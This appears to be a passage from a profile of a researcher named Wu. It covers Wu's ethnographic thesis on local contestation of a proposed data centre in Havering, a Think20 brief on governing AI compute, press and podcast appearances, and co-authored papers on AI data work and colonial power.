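In the thesis, an ethnography, Wu tried to understand how the people involved saw the dispute. They included Havering residents and members of Friends of the Earth, an environmental campaign group, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's prize notice. Ana Valdivia, who supervised the thesis, writes that she took part in some of the research.

Wu borrows the idea of friction from the anthropologist Anna Tsing's 2005 book about Indonesia's rainforests. Tsing argues that global business, often described as a smooth flow of money, goods and data, has to operate in particular places, among people with plans of their own, and that the contact changes both sides. Friction can slow things down, but nothing moves without it, just as a wheel needs to grip the road to move forward. On this view, a planning dispute over a data centre is part of how the cloud gets built.

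Wu identifies three frictions at Havering, over sustainability, necessity and marginality. The public abstract doesn't list the residents' complaints under each one, but the surrounding argument gives a fair idea of the issues.

Developers increasingly promise that data centres will be sustainable, while Wu stresses how much land, water and energy they need. Both can be right, because a new data centre may use less electricity per calculation than an old one and still put a heavy load on the local grid. Wu writes that communities responded with "local environmental knowledge", which probably means what people learn by living somewhere, such as which fields flood. Some objections have little to do with efficiency, and better cooling equipment would not satisfy someone who wants the land to stay rural. TechRadar's *‘This is rural. This is country. Leave it as it is’* is about residents' anger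 at a planned 600MW data centre in London's green belt, the ring of land around the city where planning rules restrict building.

The friction over necessity is presumably about whether anyone needs the campus, and whether it has to be in Havering. Supporters have a serious case. Banks, hospitals and ordinary websites depend on data centres, and their services would have nowhere to run if every community refused to host one. Governments also associate data centres with economic growth, national security and a place in the AI race.

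But a resident can accept all of this and still doubt that the country needs this particular building on this site. Wu's other research gives this doubt some support, because companies can train models far from London, and a foreign-owned data centre gives Britain only limited "digital sovereignty".

Havering is on London's eastern edge, and Wu writes that people there drew on stories of "perceived marginality" when they challenged the scheme. They may have felt that Havering gets what the rest of London doesn't want, or that people far away make the decisions. The same feeling could also lead someone to support the scheme, since a neglected area might welcome the investment. Wu's definition of contestation includes people who mobilise in favour of data centres, though the abstract concentrates on challenges to them.

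These arguments have since become more important in national politics. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, covers the economic impact of data centres, their effect on energy prices, their water use and whether they need to be in the UK. It also covers their treatment as nationally significant infrastructure, which moves the planning decision in England from the local council to ministers. That may speed up construction, but it is unlikely to make people in a place like Havering feel less marginal.

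### What one case can show

A single case is good for finding out how a dispute works. It can reveal that residents who seem to be complaining about water are also complaining about who gets to decide, which a survey might miss. It can't show how common such disputes are or whether Havering is typical. Wu also chose a place where people were already arguing about a data centre, so the thesis does little to explain why other communities accept data centres quietly. It is evidence of what people believe about the environmental effects, not a measurement of those effects.

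The choice of participants may also have shaped Wu's findings. The only participants Wu thanks in the prize notice are Friends of the Earth members and residents, and Wu's seminar biography lists them as a co-director of ESEA Green Lions, a British social enterprise that works on climate justice. Wu's sympathy with campaigners probably helped them gain people's trust, but a researcher who had spent the same months with the developer or the council's planners might have given a different account.

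The thesis's boldest claim is that communities "shape" the promises as well as challenge them. The best evidence would be a change in the plans, but it is unclear whether there was one. Wu's abstract, from a seminar in early 2025, describes the campus as "proposed", and the prize notice that April doesn't mention a planning decision. Neither shows where the scheme stands at the end of 2026. The council's planning records would be the place to check.

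### From Havering to the doctorate

Wu's doctorate is about how the geopolitics of AI is "localised and intimately felt", in the words of their biography on Sessionize.

The thesis treats geopolitics as background, mentioning competition over AI and the pursuit of digital sovereignty as reasons to expect more data centres. The doctorate makes it more central. If a minister said that Britain must build data centres or fall behind China, residents at a planning meeting might feel that their objections were selfish, or they might resent being asked to give up a field for a contest they never chose. A study of only the geopolitics or only the local dispute would miss this connection.

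The emphasis of Wu's research seems to have changed over time. The Grand Union DTP profile describes the research in terms of global inequality and the climate crisis. It is probably one of the older profiles, because its only press mentions are TIME and Jacobin. The newer Oxford Internet Institute profile puts geopolitics and local change first. This may only be a change of wording, since the institute still lists climate justice among Wu's interests.

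### Interviews and press comments

Wu's clearest public statement about data centres in their own words is in the prize notice. Wu says that investments in very large data centres, "driven by AI-hype", are shaping local social, political and environmental conditions, and that Havering's residents are dealing with what happens when "the cloud hits the ground". The word "hype" implies that companies are building more than people will need. If they are, residents have a stronger argument that the data centres are unnecessary. But the case for building has become harder to dismiss as AI systems have improved, and a data centre can harm the people who live near it even if demand for it is real.

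In 2025, Wu discussed data centres and the people who live near them on *Net 0++*, an episode of Alix Dunn's podcast Computer Says Maybe. The other guest was Jenna Ruddock, policy counsel at the American advocacy group Free Press. The episode notes describe data centres as "a gruesomely sharp double-edged sword" and mention local water and energy use, constant noise, and political leaders who treat AI infrastructure as a synonym for progress. According to the notes, the guests also discussed opposition in Britain and the United States. The notes are the show's summary of both guests, so their wording cannot be attributed to Wu.

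The same caution applies to the press. Wu commented for *The Hidden Environmental Impact of AI* (2024), an article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, but its most striking figures come from Alex de Vries, founder of the research company Digiconomist. De Vries estimated that an AI-generated answer to a Google search used about three watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as an ordinary search. De Vries also calculated that if Google added such answers to every search, they could easily use as much electricity as Ireland.

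The Oxford Internet Institute also lists an *Economist* article from October 2024 about the contest between superpowers over data and AI, and a *Forbes* article from April 2025 to which Wu contributed comments. The *Forbes* article is about how cloud computing turned servers and storage from equipment that an organisation owns into a kind of infrastructure. The institute describes each article in one line and doesn't report what Wu said. Its dated list of press items ends with the *Forbes* article, so it includes no comments from 2026.

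### Policy work

Wu's policy publication most relevant to people who live near data centres is *Governing Computational Infrastructure for Strong and Just AI Economies*, a brief co-written for Think20. T20 Brasil, the network's branch for Brazil's G20 presidency, published it in 2024. The brief argues that a few companies control the computing power for AI and therefore make decisions that affect everyone. It cites an estimate that Gemini Ultra, the largest of the models Wu had worked on at Google, cost about $630 million to train. Poorer countries can't spend the same money on both AI compute and health or education, but without compute they may become more dependent on richer countries.

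Wu and the other authors want the G20 to agree on three things. Governments should support open and shared alternatives, including regional facilities for countries that can't afford their own. No government should use controls built into chips to monitor or shut down computers remotely unless the countries involved agree, for example in a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments should also address the environmental harm by commissioning a global study, setting limits on energy and water for very large data centres, and creating a system to pay the communities and countries affected.

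Opposing remote control is compatible with the interest in compute governance in Wu's work with Lehdonvirta, because a government that inspects a data centre on its own territory has a very different kind of power from one that can switch off another country's chips.

The brief fits less well with the Havering thesis. If more countries are to have their own AI compute, more people will have to live near it. Limits on water use and payments would help them, but payments don't address the objection that the building is unnecessary, and the brief doesn't specify who would count as affected or who would pay.

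Some of the brief's supporting claims are weak. It says that one advanced AI chip can use more energy than the average American household, citing an article about the 700-watt H100. An H100 running continuously would use about 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year, while the average American household uses over 10,000. The brief also mentions strong doubts in the industry that larger models would be more capable, a view that was common in 2024 but now looks wrong.

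Wu has worked as a research policy consultant to the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and co-wrote the OECD working paper on measuring public cloud compute. Wu's contributor page at the AI Now Institute describes their research on the political economy of AI infrastructure but doesn't name anything Wu wrote for the institute.

### The workers behind AI

Wu's papers in *Philosophy & Technology* and *Big Data & Society* are about the workers who prepare data for AI systems, another group that the image of a weightless cloud tends to hide. Wu wrote both papers with the social scientist James Muldoon.

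In *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, Muldoon and Wu (2023) draw on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who argued that colonial patterns of power survived the end of colonial rule, in control over the economy, political authority, gender and knowledge. Muldoon and Wu concentrate on the economy and knowledge. They argue that the AI supply chain continues old inequalities between countries, that Western companies profit from badly paid work in poorer countries, and that the industry presents Western ideas as universal and sidelines other ideas.

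One objection is that companies send work wherever wages are low, whatever the country's history. Muldoon and Wu would reply that colonialism helps explain why wages are lower in some places. That is plausible, but the theory is so broad that it's hard to say what evidence would count against it. It also doesn't fit China well, since China is a leading AI power outside the West.

The journal received the paper in February 2023, when Wu was probably working at Google DeepMind. If Wu was already a co-author then, they were criticising the power of companies like Google while working for one.

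The second paper, *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024), is more practical. Wu is the third of its four authors, before Mark Graham of the Oxford Internet Institute. The paper aims to clarify a confusing vocabulary. Researchers had used terms such as "microwork", "ghost work" and "crowdwork" for overlapping kinds of labour, some of which have nothing to do with AI. The paper uses "AI data work" to mean preparing and checking the data and outputs on which AI systems depend. The term excludes the work of engineers who design the models, and of social media moderators whose decisions don't feed into AI.

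The paper distinguishes six types of institution that organise this work and describes the stages through which data passes on its way into a model. One important distinction is between people who pick up small tasks on an online platform, often for a few cents each, and people who work in an office for an outsourcing company. The office workers have managers and may have long-term jobs, and earlier research had paid them less attention.

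Part of the evidence comes from visits in April and May 2023 to three offices of one outsourcing company, in Nairobi, Kenya, and Gulu, Uganda. The team observed the work, heard presentations from management and interviewed 46 workers and managers. The company specialised in images and video, so its methods may differ from those of companies that prepare text for chatbots, but the team also drew on more than a decade of earlier fieldwork in Africa and Asia.

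Wu's next publication on these themes may be the handbook for Edward Elgar. Sessionize lists its title as *Handbook for a Research Agenda for Critical AI*, but lists no co-editors or publication date. Edward Elgar publishes handbooks and "research agenda" books as separate series, so the final title may well be different.
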